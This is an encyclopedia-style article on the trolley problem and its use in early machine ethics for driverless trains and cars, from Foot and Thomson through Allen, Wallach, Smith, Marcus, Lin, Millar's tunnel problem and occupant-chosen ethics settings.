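# The trolley problem and driverless cars in early machine ethics

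## Background: the trolley problem and how a driverless car chooses its path

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may kill one person to save several. It began in an argument about abortion, and its best-known cases involve a runaway trolley, or tram, heading towards five people on a track. Nearly forty years after the puzzle began, in 2006, writers on machine ethics started using these cases to ask what a driverless vehicle should do when every option hurts someone. From 2012 this became the best-known moral question about driverless cars, meaning cars whose software does all the driving on at least some roads. Philosophers still dispute how well the puzzle fits such cars, because its cases leave out the uncertainty of real traffic.

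### The driver, the bystander and the footbridge

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) examined the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers used to decide which operations a doctor may perform on a pregnant woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine distinguishes what a person intends, whether as an end or as a means, from what the person merely foresees. Under the doctrine, a person is sometimes permitted to knowingly cause a harm as a side effect when intending the same harm would be wrong.

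To test it, Foot compared two cases. In the first, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, a tram is out of control, and its driver can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot first used the example of a pilot choosing whether to crash his aeroplane in a more or less inhabited area, then switched to the tram to make the case more like the judge's. She took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, and thought most people would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent one. She wanted to know why we judge the cases differently when both exchange one life for five.

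A defender of double effect can answer that the judge needs the innocent man to die, while the driver does not need anyone to die. Foot remarked that if the man on the track survived by finding a foothold in the side of the tunnel, the driver would not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. But she thought another case counted against the doctrine. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong.

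Foot herself explains the cases by distinguishing negative duties, which forbid injuring people, from positive duties, which require helping them. She holds that negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge and the hospital would injure one person to help others, which is much harder to justify.

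Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the puzzle its name in a 1976 paper. In *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 volume of essays, Lillehammer quotes her first wording: why may Edward, a trolley driver, turn his trolley to save five, when David, a surgeon, may not cut up a healthy man whose organs would save five patients? Thomson also challenged Foot's account with a case that the lecture slides *Thomson’s Other Method of Trolley Cases* reproduce. Frank is a passenger on a trolley whose driver shouts that the brakes have failed and then dies of shock. Because Frank is only a passenger, if he does nothing he lets the five die and does not kill them, which on Foot's account puts him in the surgeon's position. Yet it seems that he may turn the trolley.

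In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the passenger with a bystander who sees that the driver has fainted and that there is a switch beside the track. Throwing the switch will send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson judged that the bystander may throw it. She contrasted this with a case she had first used in 1976, in which you are standing on a footbridge over the track next to a very fat man, heavy enough to stop the trolley. Pushing him onto the track would save the five but kill him. Everybody she asked said that you may not push him.

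### Two distinctions, and why they are not enough

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is easy to confuse with the distinction between intending and foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives examples that show the difference. A motorist who drives into one person to avoid killing a larger number kills her without intending her death. Someone who leaves a child to drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it.

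Sorting the main cases by both distinctions shows why the puzzle has lasted. As a rough test for intending, the third column shows whether the plan would fail if the one person were not there.

| Case | The choice | Does the rescue need the one? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | kill one or kill five | no | may turn |
| Judge | kill one or let five die | yes | may not frame him |
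| Surgeon | kill one or let five die | yes | may not operate |
| Hospital gas | kill one or let five die | no | may not make the gas |
| Bystander at the switch | kill one or let five die | no | may turn |
| Footbridge | kill one or let five die | yes | may not push |
| Loop | kill one or let five die | yes | may turn, in Thomson's view |

The loop is a variant of the bystander's case in which the side track curves back towards the five, so that only the body of the man on the side track keeps the trolley from reaching them. The bystander then needs him just as the surgeon needs the healthy patient. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. Even someone who disagrees about the loop still has to explain why the bystander and hospital gas cases get opposite verdicts when they match in both columns.

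Thomson proposed looking at how the agent saves the five. The bystander redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, while in the hospital case the agent creates a new threat, the fumes. Pushing the man off the footbridge also redirects the trolley's threat onto one person, but it does so by violating an important right of his, the right not to be toppled off a bridge. Turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself violate anyone's rights. Thomson thought this fitted the verdicts, but admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain such an exemption.

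Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, added a case in which Foot's reasoning seems too permissive. Suppose the driver will kill the five unless he stops the trolley, and he can stop it only by pressing a button that topples the fat man into its path. He must choose between killing one and killing five, so Foot's reasoning seems to let him press the button, but Kamm thinks he plainly may not.

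### What philosophers mean by the "problem"

These writers mainly wanted to explain why the verdicts differ between cases in which the numbers are the same, not to decide what the tram driver should do, which Foot thought was easy. A principle that gives the right verdict in one case but the wrong one in a similar case does not solve this problem. Kamm asks more generally, if there is a constraint against harming people who threaten nobody, even for a greater good, what exactly it forbids, given that it seems to allow turning the trolley. On this reading, the surgeon's case is part of the trolley problem even though it involves no trolley. Nyholm (2023) uses the term the same way when writing about cars in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

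This also explains why the cases are so odd. Kamm compares them to scientific experiments because they are designed so that one theory permits an act that a rival theory forbids. Pointing out that a real driver might sound a horn would not help test the theories against each other.

People outside philosophy, and often philosophers too, use "trolley problem" more loosely to mean any forced choice about whom a vehicle kills. Most writing on driverless cars uses the phrase this way. The difference matters because a decision about whom to kill is enough to answer the loose version but not the strict one, which requires a theory.

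The verdicts are less secure than the early papers suggest. In PhilPeople's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 67% favoured throwing the switch and 21% opposed it (weighted figures); in 2009 the shares were 68% and 17%. Thomson herself changed sides in 2008. As Kamm recounts, she imagined a bystander who could also send the trolley onto himself. Thomson argued that he need not give up his own life, but that he may not then impose on a stranger a sacrifice he declines to make. She concluded that a bystander may not turn the trolley even when the stranger's track is the only other one. Kamm defends something closer to Thomson's earlier view, as does William FitzPatrick. According to Lillehammer, FitzPatrick thinks reasonable norms for sharing risk in public places make it permissible to throw the switch.

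Thomson never withdrew her view that the driver may turn the trolley, and in the same 2008 paper she used the example of a car to explain that a driver who does nothing still kills. A motorist sees five people on the street ahead and his brakes fail. He can carry on, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel, he runs the five down, and he cannot plausibly say that he merely let them die.

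### Machine ethics and robot ethics

When software drives the car, its designers face the question. Researchers study it in two overlapping fields. Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral decision-making into machines. Its researchers might ask what rule a car should follow when it cannot avoid hitting someone, how to write that rule in a form a computer can apply, and whether a machine that applies it really makes moral decisions. Robot ethics is the wider study of the moral questions raised by making and using robots. Many of these are about people's conduct, such as whether a company may test unfinished software on a public road and who should compensate the victim of a crash. The trolley problem entered the discussion of vehicles through machine ethics, which helps explain why so much of that discussion is about the last second before an impact.

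### How the car chooses its path

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the car can do all the driving under all conditions. At level 4, the car can do all the driving under certain conditions, such as within a mapped district. Driverless cars are at levels 4 and 5. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, uses the example of a pedestrian at a crossing to describe what the software has to do.

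1. The car senses its surroundings. Cameras pick up lane markings and road edges, radar and lidar measure distances by radio waves and by laser light, and ultrasonic sensors detect kerbs and vehicles close by.
2. Software turns the readings into objects. It has to detect that something is standing at the kerb, recognise it as a pedestrian and work out where it is.
3. The software predicts what each object will do next, for instance whether the pedestrian will step into the road.
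4. The planner, the part of the software that picks the car's path and speed over the next few seconds, chooses a response such as slowing down, and other software turns the choice into braking and steering.

The whole cycle repeats many times a second. In one common design, the planner generates many candidate paths and scores each one, with penalties for getting close to other road users, braking hard or losing time. The car follows the path with the best score until the next cycle. Other developers train a single neural network to go from camera images to steering more or less directly, which LaCroix calls end-to-end learning.

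In either design, people settle how the car will respond to danger before the danger arises. LaCroix points out that a car can only make a decision in a crash if it has been programmed or trained to make one. With a scoring planner, engineers choose what counts against a path and by how much. With a trained network, they choose the examples and the measure of success, but they know less about how the car will respond, because crashes are rare in driving data and the network may have been trained on few or none. What the car does on a given day still depends on what its sensors detect. But the way it turns sensor readings into a manoeuvre is already set, as it is in a car that always brakes hard and stays in its lane, even if nobody on the team ever discussed whom the car should hit.

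### When a collision is unavoidable

A collision is unavoidable when no braking or steering still available to the car can prevent it. Stopping distances show how quickly this can happen. A car's braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with firm braking of 8 m/s² on a dry road, that is about 12 m. If the brakes take half a second to engage after a person appears, the car travels another 7 m at full speed, for a total of about 19 m.

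If someone steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time even with no delay. It hits the person at about 21 km/h unless it can steer clear. With the half-second delay, it has only 3 m left to brake and hits the person at about 43 km/h.

Steering is limited in the same way. Suppose the tyres can push the car sideways as hard as they can slow it down, and the car swerves without braking. If it reacts immediately, it moves about 2 m sideways before it reaches the person, which may be enough to miss them. If a cyclist is riding in that space, the car faces the kind of choice that reminded people of the trolley problem. If it reacts half a second late, it moves only about 20 cm, which leaves it almost no choice.

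At 30 km/h, with the same brakes and the same delay, the car stops in about 8.5 m and hits nobody.

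## From driverless trains to driverless cars: the first uses of the puzzle, 2006 to 2013

Writers on machine ethics applied the trolley problem to driverless trains before driverless cars. By 2006 computers were driving trains at many airports and on some metro lines, while driverless cars were still experimental. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) opened *Why Machine Ethics?* with the runaway trolley, the crew of five and the lone worker on the other branch. They asked what the reader would do as Foot's tram driver, and then what a computer or robot would do in the driver's place. The paper appeared in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine for computer scientists.

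### Driverless trains as a "first frontier"

Allen and colleagues suggested that trolley cases could be among the first frontiers for machine ethics, because driverless trains have to make split-second decisions that can kill people. They thought dilemmas like the basic trolley case become more likely as a rail network becomes more complex. They changed the case by putting a child on one branch and five railway workers on the other, and asked whether this should affect the choice if a driverless train had this information. They did not answer, remarking only that the trains of the day were "ethically oblivious", since nothing in the software represented the moral side of a choice.

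Allen and colleagues moved from this example to an argument for building artificial moral agents, meaning machines that assess whether their options are ethically acceptable before they act. Hundreds of engineers, often in different companies, contribute to a complex machine, so no single person fully understands how the parts will interact. Engineers therefore often cannot predict what the machine will do in a new situation, and they cannot settle every response in advance. Making them more aware of the values in their designs will help but will not be enough, so the machine itself has to detect that an action could hurt someone and choose accordingly. Nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, they noted, but the lack of blame does not protect people from a more complicated machine that is no better able to detect the harm it might do. They put off the question of whether an artificial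 moral agent would really be moral and required only that it act as if it were.

The trolley case fits this argument less well than its place at the top of the article suggests. The argument is about situations that designers did not foresee, but they can foresee a runaway train at a fork. A railway could set a one-line rule in advance, such as taking the track with fewer people on it. To follow the rule, a train would need good sensors but no capacity for moral judgment. The case better supports a more modest claim, that even a one-line rule is a moral choice that somebody has to make.

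Allen and colleagues recounted that London first tested driverless trains in April 1964, but human drivers still took the trains through the stations because rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers doubted the safety claims. The researchers expected a good safety record to overcome some of this resistance. But they felt sure that most passengers would still want human judgment in some crises, including those with an ethical side, of which a runaway train at a fork is one example.

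Anderson and Anderson (2011) kept the example of driverless trains when they summarised the article for new readers in their *Introduction* to one part of an anthology. They gave the trains' split-second decisions as the article's first reason for adding ethics to machines.

### A robot on the footbridge

In their book on the same subject, *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen used the trolley cases differently, to show how complex people's responses to ethical questions are, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Wallach (2009) made the point at more length in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, an article for *Philosophy Now*. Most people would throw the switch, but only a small percentage would push the man off the footbridge. Wallach concluded that most people's moral intuitions do not follow a simple count of lives. A machine programmed to save the greatest number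 would therefore do things most people refuse to do.

Wallach then put a robot on the bridge and asked whether you would program it to push the man, even if you would not push him yourself. He noted that the robot might find another way, such as jumping in front of the train. A human bystander who jumps will die, and Thomson's 2008 argument against throwing the switch depended on the bystander being allowed to decline that sacrifice. A robot has no life to sacrifice, so a judgment about what a person should do does not automatically apply to a robot in the same situation.

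Wallach's article also replaced the driver in the 2006 version with a signalman at a switch. This would have mattered to Foot, since only the driver has to kill somebody. Wallach did not discuss which of them a computer resembles. A computer driving the train looks more like the driver, and one that controls only the switch looks more like the signalman.

Wallach and Allen doubted that engineers could program an ethical theory into a machine and leave it to work out the right action, an approach they called "top-down". The review reports that they found the approach computationally unworkable for decisions in real time. Wallach explained in his article that a computer applying utilitarianism would need extensive knowledge of the world, of human psychology and of the effects of actions to work out which action does the most good. He expected that a satisfactory machine would need to combine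 rules with learning from experience and with other abilities, such as reading people's emotions.

Wallach and Allen discuss driverless cars in the book's last chapter, in a passage about lawsuits. Wallach (2010) published a talk in which he read the passage aloud. The passage uses an example from Peter Norvig of Google, in which computers drive half the cars on US highways and deaths fall from about 42,000 a year to 31,000. The question is whether the companies selling those cars would be rewarded or would face ten thousand lawsuits over the deaths that people blamed on the computers. Wallach and Allen compared the cars to a new drug that lowers the death rate from heart disease but kills some patients through side effects, and they thought the law could cope with both. Norvig's example does not involve a choice between two victims on the road.

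### Trolley cases as logic programs

Meanwhile two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya, had turned trolley cases into working programs. Their 2009 paper *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, which extends a 2007 version, uses logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They took six cases from John Mikhail, who had asked people from many backgrounds for their verdicts.

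For the bystander's case, the program contains the facts that there is a side track and that a man named John is standing on it. It lists two possible decisions, to watch or to throw the switch, and has rules that lead from each decision to an ending. If the bystander watches, five people die. If he throws the switch, the five survive and one person dies, and the ending includes a label marking the killing as not intentional.

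The footbridge program labels an ending an intentional killing if the heavy object that stops the trolley is a human being, but not if it is a rock. A constraint then rejects any decision that leads to an intentional killing, and a preference rule selects the remaining decision with the fewest deaths. On the footbridge, the constraint rules out the push, so watching is the only decision left, even though five people die.

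| Case | What keeps the trolley from the five | Label on the one death | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | the side track | not intentional | throw the switch |
| Footbridge | the man's body | intentional | watch |
| Loop | the man's body | intentional | watch |
| Man in front of a heavy object on the side track | the object | not intentional | throw the switch |
| Switch that drops a man off a bridge | the man's body | intentional | watch |
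| Switch that collapses a bridge with a man on it | the bridge | not intentional | throw the switch |

All six choices agree with the verdicts Mikhail reported. Pereira and Saptawijaya also tried a footbridge with both a man and a rock on it, and the program chose to push the rock. Because the program applies the constraint before it counts lives, it would reject pushing the man no matter how many people that would save.

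In the loop case, the program's verdict depends on how it defines intentional killing. Mikhail's respondents thought it wrong to turn the trolley onto the loop, while Thomson defended it in 1985 and most moral philosophers, according to Michael Otsuka, think it permissible. To get the philosophers' verdict, Pereira and Saptawijaya used Kamm's principle of triple effect, which distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because the harm will occur. Kamm argues that the bystander turns the trolley onto the loop because it will hit the man there, but not in order to hit him. Someone who turns the trolley onto an empty loop and then shoves a man onto the track does intend the man to be hit. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore redefined intentional killing to cover only placing a man on the track. The new program throws the switch if a man is already standing on the loop, but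 does not put anyone on an empty loop.

These programs showed that a programmer can state double effect precisely enough for a computer to apply it and use it to distinguish cases with the same number of deaths. They did not show that a computer can tell on its own when a killing is a means to an end, because Pereira and Saptawijaya coded each case separately and wrote the rules that attach the labels. In the bystander program, the rule for throwing the switch includes the label "not intentional". The agreement with Mikhail's results is also weak support for the principle, since Pereira and Saptawijaya had chosen it because it already fitted people's verdicts.

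Foot used her hospital gas case, which is not among the six cases, as an objection to double effect, and turning the doctrine into code does not answer that objection. The sixth patient plays no part in saving the other five, so the same style of coding would label the death unintentional. The preference rule would then favour one death over five, and the program would choose to make the gas.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews nevertheless thought that the programs undercut Wallach and Allen's doubts about top-down design in *Moral Machines*, and liked that people can understand the program's reasons for a choice. That praise is fair, since anyone can find the line that rules out the push. But Wallach and Allen's doubts were about decisions in real time, and these programs dealt with a handful of options whose outcomes were certain. Wallach and Allen's blog linked to the papers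 in a September 2009 post, *More on Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*. Pereira and Saptawijaya suggested health care, rather than vehicles, as a field where machines would face moral dilemmas, and hoped that their models might also help to teach morality to children.

The reviewer's simpler objection to the train example was that nobody worries about trolley problems in lifts. A lift is a kind of driverless train, and its enclosed shaft keeps people out of its way. Many driverless metros use fences and platform doors to keep people off the track. A car on an ordinary street has no such protection, and by early 2012 Google's experimental cars had reportedly driven about 200,000 miles.

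### Two trucks and a motorcyclist

People close to Google's project had reportedly said that nothing would catch its car by surprise, and that the car "always does the right thing". Bryant Walker Smith, a law fellow at Stanford, objected to both statements in *Driving at Perfection* in March 2012. He was using a forced choice of this kind for driverless cars eight months before Marcus's better-known essay, and other legal writers may have done so earlier.

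Smith's technical objection was that systems fail, and that Google had not driven far enough to know how often its own would. Its cars had reportedly driven 1,000 miles without any human intervention. Smith calculated that they would have to drive at least 725,000 miles in representative conditions, with no crash and no human help, before anyone could say with 99% confidence that they crashed less often than ordinary cars. For fatal crashes alone, the distance was 300 million miles. He used rough figures for 2009 to estimate that one vehicle crashes for every 160,000 miles that Americans drive. At that rate, the probability of driving m miles without a crash is e^(−m/160,000), which drops below 1% at about 737,000 miles. Smith's figure is slightly lower, probably because he used less rounded data.

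His moral objection was that nobody had said what "the right thing" is. He asked readers to imagine driving along a narrow mountain road between two big trucks when the brakes of the one behind fail, and to decide who dies. If you stay in your lane, the trucks will crush you. If you veer right, you go off a cliff, and if you veer left, you hit a motorcyclist.

Smith's case differs from the usual trolley cases because, if you are alone in the car, one person dies whatever you do. You can save yourself only by hitting the motorcyclist. A rule that minimises deaths therefore cannot choose between the two options. Pereira and Saptawijaya's preference rule favours inaction when the numbers are equal, so it would leave you between the trucks, but they gave no moral reason for treating ties that way.

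Smith did not propose a rule. He thought such situations were rare and might become rarer, but he expected people to make more of these judgments in advance, openly or by default. He listed engineers, companies, regulators, lawyers and consumers among those who might make them. He asked how a car should balance the welfare of its occupants against the welfare of others, and who should decide. He also wrote that carmakers were already making such trade-offs. Antilock brakes without electronic stability control, he noted, reduce the risk of a fatal collision for people outside the vehicle but may increase it for people inside. In this real example, engineers shift risk between groups through an ordinary component, years before any particular crash.

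Smith meant the trucks mainly as a warning. He was optimistic about automated driving and admired Google's progress, but he worried that people who expected perfect cars would be unpleasantly surprised. In 2015 he also warned against the puzzle.

### Marcus's school bus

In November 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay in *The New Yorker* called *Moral Machines*, which is also the title of Wallach and Allen's book. The blog post *Can machines be programmed to make moral judgments?* (2012) recounts his example, in which your car is crossing a bridge at fifty miles an hour when a school bus carrying forty children crosses its path. The car can swerve, possibly killing you, or keep going and put all forty children at risk. There are only milliseconds to decide, so the computer has to make the choice.

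Marcus presented this as a design problem. *Moral code*, a post on Nicholas Carr's blog, quotes him looking ahead to a time when "it will no longer be optional for machines to have ethical systems". Allen and colleagues had made a similar argument about trains, but the reader is now in the vehicle and may be the one who dies, whereas Foot's driver was not in danger on either track. Marcus also discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are the first rules for machines that many people think of.

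Other writers picked up the example within days and altered it. *Can machines be programmed to make moral judgments?* connected it with experiments on runaway trolleys and asked how much harder such choices would be to program than to make. A philosophy-blog post, *Moral Machines--From Whose Point of View* (2012), made the outcomes harsher: if you swerve, you expect to die, and if you brake, you expect to hit the bus fast enough to kill many of the children while your airbag protects you. Carr replaced the bus with three children on the pavement of the bridge who are pushed into the road in a scuffle.

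Carr's change makes the case more believable, because children on foot would have no protection from a car at fifty miles an hour. Children on a school bus would. A car weighs perhaps 1.5 tonnes and a full-size school bus ten or more, so if they collided at a right angle and stuck together, the bus would pick up about an eighth of the car's speed, or roughly 6 miles an hour. Unless the car knocked the bus off the bridge, the person in the car would probably be in more danger than most of the children. The original wording also has the car "keep going", as if it had no brakes. The choice of one life against forty therefore depends on assumptions about the crash that Marcus did not defend.

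John Pavlus objected to the whole approach in *MIT Technology Review*, in a passage reproduced by Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction*. He thought the real problems with such cars would be practical ones of product and interface design, within the limits of politics and economics. He predicted that designers, lawyers and consumers, not philosophers, would decide what counts as an acceptable moral machine. Smith had named many of the same people in March, but he had also argued that design decisions are never free of values. On that view, the question is still a moral one when designers answer it.

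### Lin's two articles

By July 2013 the bus was a stock example. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, called it "the school-bus variant of the classic trolley problem" in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*, published in Wired. In Lin's version, a car on a narrow road detects that it is about to hit the bus head-on, so it swerves into a ditch or a tree and kills its occupant.

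Lin thought that this was probably the right outcome, since it saves thirty or so children, though he was troubled by the lack of consent. A driver may choose to give up her own life, but here the choice is programmed into the car. He asked whether buyers and passengers should be told how a car will behave in such a crash, and whether anyone should ride without giving informed consent. He also imagined a carload of teenagers in place of the bus, playing "chicken" with the car because they know it will always swerve. Even if a rule seems right for a single crash, people may exploit it once they know about it, a problem that the philosophers' one-off cases do not raise.

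Most of that article is about a trade similar to the one in Norvig's example, but on a much larger scale. About 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads. If driverless cars halved that number, Lin wrote, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and being involved in the deaths of 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. If the cars instead saved all 32,000 of the original victims but killed 31,000 new ones, there would still be 1,000 fewer deaths, but he doubted that we would accept that trade as quickly. He thought that requiring the cars to save two or three times as many people as they kill would only draw an arbitrary line.

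He answered that chance largely picks today's victims. If they have no special claim to be the ones who die, then replacing them with other unlucky people need not wrong anyone. He also argued that nobody has a right never to be the victim of an accident, so the change need not violate the new victims' rights. This argument works best for accidents that nobody could have prevented. A person who dies because a company released software with a known fault has a much stronger complaint than the victim of such an accident.

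Lin introduced the trolley problem itself in his other 2013 article, *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, published in The Atlantic. He described the bystander and the large man on the bridge, explained the differences between killing and letting die and between intending and foreseeing, and mentioned driverless trains, as Allen and colleagues had. He then gave a reason for treating a car's software differently from a driver. We may forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a split second, because she had no time to think. Programmers do have time, so their choice is closer to a premeditated act than a reflex, and they bear more responsibility for a bad result.

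That argument is strong, and it applies to every rule programmers might choose, including a rule to brake hard and stay in the lane. Programmers who choose that rule without thinking about cyclists or passengers are still responsible for it. But the argument does not show that they must write separate instructions for trolley cases, or rank adults against children, as Lin suggested they might have to. One general rule could cover those cases along with many others, and programmers could defend it by how well it works overall.

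Lin meant his examples as a design problem and as a warning to the industry. He wanted companies to discuss the ethics early instead of waiting for a public backlash. He did not claim that the trolley problem would supply the answers. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* later listed Lin's 2013 work and Wallach and Allen's book under "Trolley Optimism", the view that engineers can find the right verdict in a trolley case and program cars to follow it. The label fits neither very well. Lin called ethics by numbers alone naive and incomplete, and said that rights, duties and conflicting values often matter too. Wallach used the cases to show that ethics does not reduce to a simple algorithm. Pereira and Saptawijaya came much closer to the procedure the label describes, though they were not writing about cars.

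In The Atlantic, Lin also replied to readers who thought a car would almost never face a trolley case. He wrote that programmers have to tell a car what to do in every situation they can foresee, however rare. His reply shows that a car needs some response to an unavoidable collision, but not how much effort choosing that response deserves compared with, say, improving brakes or sensors.

His everyday examples make a better case for thinking about ethics in advance. When an animal runs into the road, a car has to brake or swerve, and the best choice depends on whether the road is slippery, whether another car is close behind and whether the animal is a raccoon or a cow. In another example, a small branch sticks out into the road and nothing is coming the other way. A human driver would drift across the centre line to go round it. A car programmed never to cross a double yellow line might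 stop abruptly, and the driver behind might run into it.

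## The tunnel problem: should the maker, the occupant or the law decide?

In 2012 Smith asked who should make these choices, and in 2013 Lin worried that a car might kill an occupant who had never agreed to it. Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, combined the two concerns in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article published that June on the robotics site Robohub. In Millar's scenario, you are riding in a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road but trips and falls in the middle of the lane, blocking the entrance. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

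Millar called this the tunnel problem and described it as a modified trolley problem. With one person on each side, counting lives gives no answer, as in Smith's case of the two trucks. Millar thought the case had no obviously correct answer of any kind. Designers who pick one outcome for all such crashes act as if it had such an answer, and he thought their choice could only be arbitrary. So he also asked who has the moral authority to decide how the car reacts. He thought people had barely discussed this because programming the car is plainly the designers' job. He objected that being able to program a car does not entitle designers to impose a moral decision on everyone who rides in it.

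### The analogy with medical consent

Millar argued that the tunnel problem is an end-of-life decision for the person in the car. In medicine, patients make these decisions themselves. They decide whether to have chemotherapy for cancer, or whether staff should try to restart their heart when they are dying. Doctors who override such wishes are guilty of paternalism, and Millar saw the same wrong in designers settling the tunnel case without asking the occupant, which he called "paternalism by design". A very old occupant might always choose to die in place of a child, an animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer, and perhaps most people would choose not to swerve. Millar thought all of these choices were reasonable and that the occupant should be the one to make them.

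Millar did not want carmakers to ask about everything, since that would make the cars impossible to design and delay their safety benefits. He noted that hospitals seek consent in proportion to what is at stake. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016), he gave the example of a patient who has agreed to a course of intensive care, after which a nurse can choose among many drugs without asking again. The same paper includes a closer medical parallel to the car. Jane has an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks her heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. She is dying of cancer and wants it off, but her physician refuses to deactivate it. The device will then carry out the physician's decision about her death at a moment when no doctor is acting, much as a car would carry out its designers' decision at the tunnel.

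The analogy with Jane's case fails in one respect, because only her own life is at risk if her physician turns the defibrillator off, whereas in the tunnel the child dies if the occupant chooses to live. The philosopher Roger Crisp discussed Millar's case on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, and a reader there suggested a better comparison, in which two patients are waiting for the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most people would keep it for themselves. The reader concluded that when two lives are at stake, neither party should decide alone, so the decision has to come from outside, through government regulation.

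This objection defeats half of Millar's proposal. Consent can explain why the occupant may choose the wall, because she is giving up her own life, as a patient does by refusing resuscitation. But no patient's consent covers the killing of a stranger, so consent cannot explain why she may choose the child's death. Millar's later paper *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* supports the objection. It introduced the term "moral users" for everyone whose moral situation a technology affects, and counted Jane's partner and her physician among them. The child in the road must also be a moral user of the car, but nobody can ask the child's preference when the owner chooses the settings.

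Crisp also objected that if the tunnel case has no right answer, it is unclear why some answers are unacceptable, as Millar thought when he called it absurd to let someone choose a program that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp thought it simpler to suppose that one answer within a range is right, but that we do not know which one. Individuals could then choose within the range, as Millar wanted, because nobody else knows better.

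Crisp then argued for swerving, drawing on work by the philosopher Will MacAskill. Some people think that a driver who carries on kills the child unjustly, while few think that a driver does wrong by giving up her own life. A driver who is unsure and wants to minimise the chance of acting wrongly should therefore swerve. Crisp thought that, other things being equal, designers should program cars to do the same. One reader replied that people approve of the swerve because the driver chooses it, and that few would approve of forcing the sacrifice on her. This is a convincing objection to designers making the choice, and it matches Thomson's later view of the bystander. Crisp's argument still holds as advice to an occupant who can choose the car's settings.

 

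Crisp also considered someone who, like Lin's teenagers, steps out on purpose to make a car swerve. He thought that if cars cannot tell such a person from a child who has tripped, perhaps they should all stay on course in either case.

### What Robohub's readers answered

Millar's article invited readers to vote on the case. The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank that studies the design and regulation of robots, analysed the votes with his help and published the results on Robohub as *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014). Asked to imagine themselves as the only passenger, 64% of respondents said the car should go straight on and kill the child, and 36% said it should swerve and kill the passenger. About 48% found the question easy, including roughly half of each group.

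Asked who should decide, 44% of respondents chose the passenger, 33% chose lawmakers and 12% chose the manufacturer or designers. In an interview that Stokes (2014) published as *The ethics of driverless cars*, Millar said the support for lawmakers had surprised him. Many of those who chose lawmakers wanted all cars to behave in a standard way so that people would know what to expect, others wanted someone else to make the decision for them, and neither group was asking for the autonomy that Millar wanted to protect.

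The poll is weak evidence about the public. It had 113 respondents, 93 men and 20 women, and 43% were between 25 and 34. They were readers of a robotics site who chose to take part, and many had presumably just read Millar's case for letting the passenger decide. Even in a random sample of that size, the 64% would have a margin of error of about nine points, and the gap between 44% and 33% could easily be chance. Nobody aged 45 or over chose lawmakers, but that group may have been very small.

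Academics nevertheless cited the numbers. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites the 64% as evidence that most people would choose selfish settings. Millar later wrote in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* that 77% had denied designers the moral authority to decide. That figure seems to combine the votes for passengers and for lawmakers, who have little in common except that they are not designers. But he warned designers not to read too much into such polls, since even a strong majority can be wrong about how a robot should behave.

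### A knob for the occupant

An ethics setting is a rule, fixed in advance, for how a car ranks harms to different people in a crash. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) worked out how an occupant might choose a setting and how the law might treat that choice. They imagined a control with three positions. An altruistic car always sacrifices its occupants to save other people, and an egoistic car always sacrifices other people to save its occupants. An impartial car minimises deaths, and if the numbers are equal it follows a default or picks at random. At Millar's tunnel, an egoistic car hits the child and an altruistic car hits the wall. An impartial car has to use its default or pick at random, because one person dies either way.

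Contissa and colleagues' case for the knob is mainly legal. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity for people who do harm to escape a serious danger that they did not cause and could not otherwise avoid, if the harm is proportionate. They thought this defence could protect a human driver who stays on course to save her own life, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer making that choice for her is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence covers him. An occupant who sets the knob does have her own life at stake, so the defence might protect her from criminal punishment. She might still owe compensation, and her insurer would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting.

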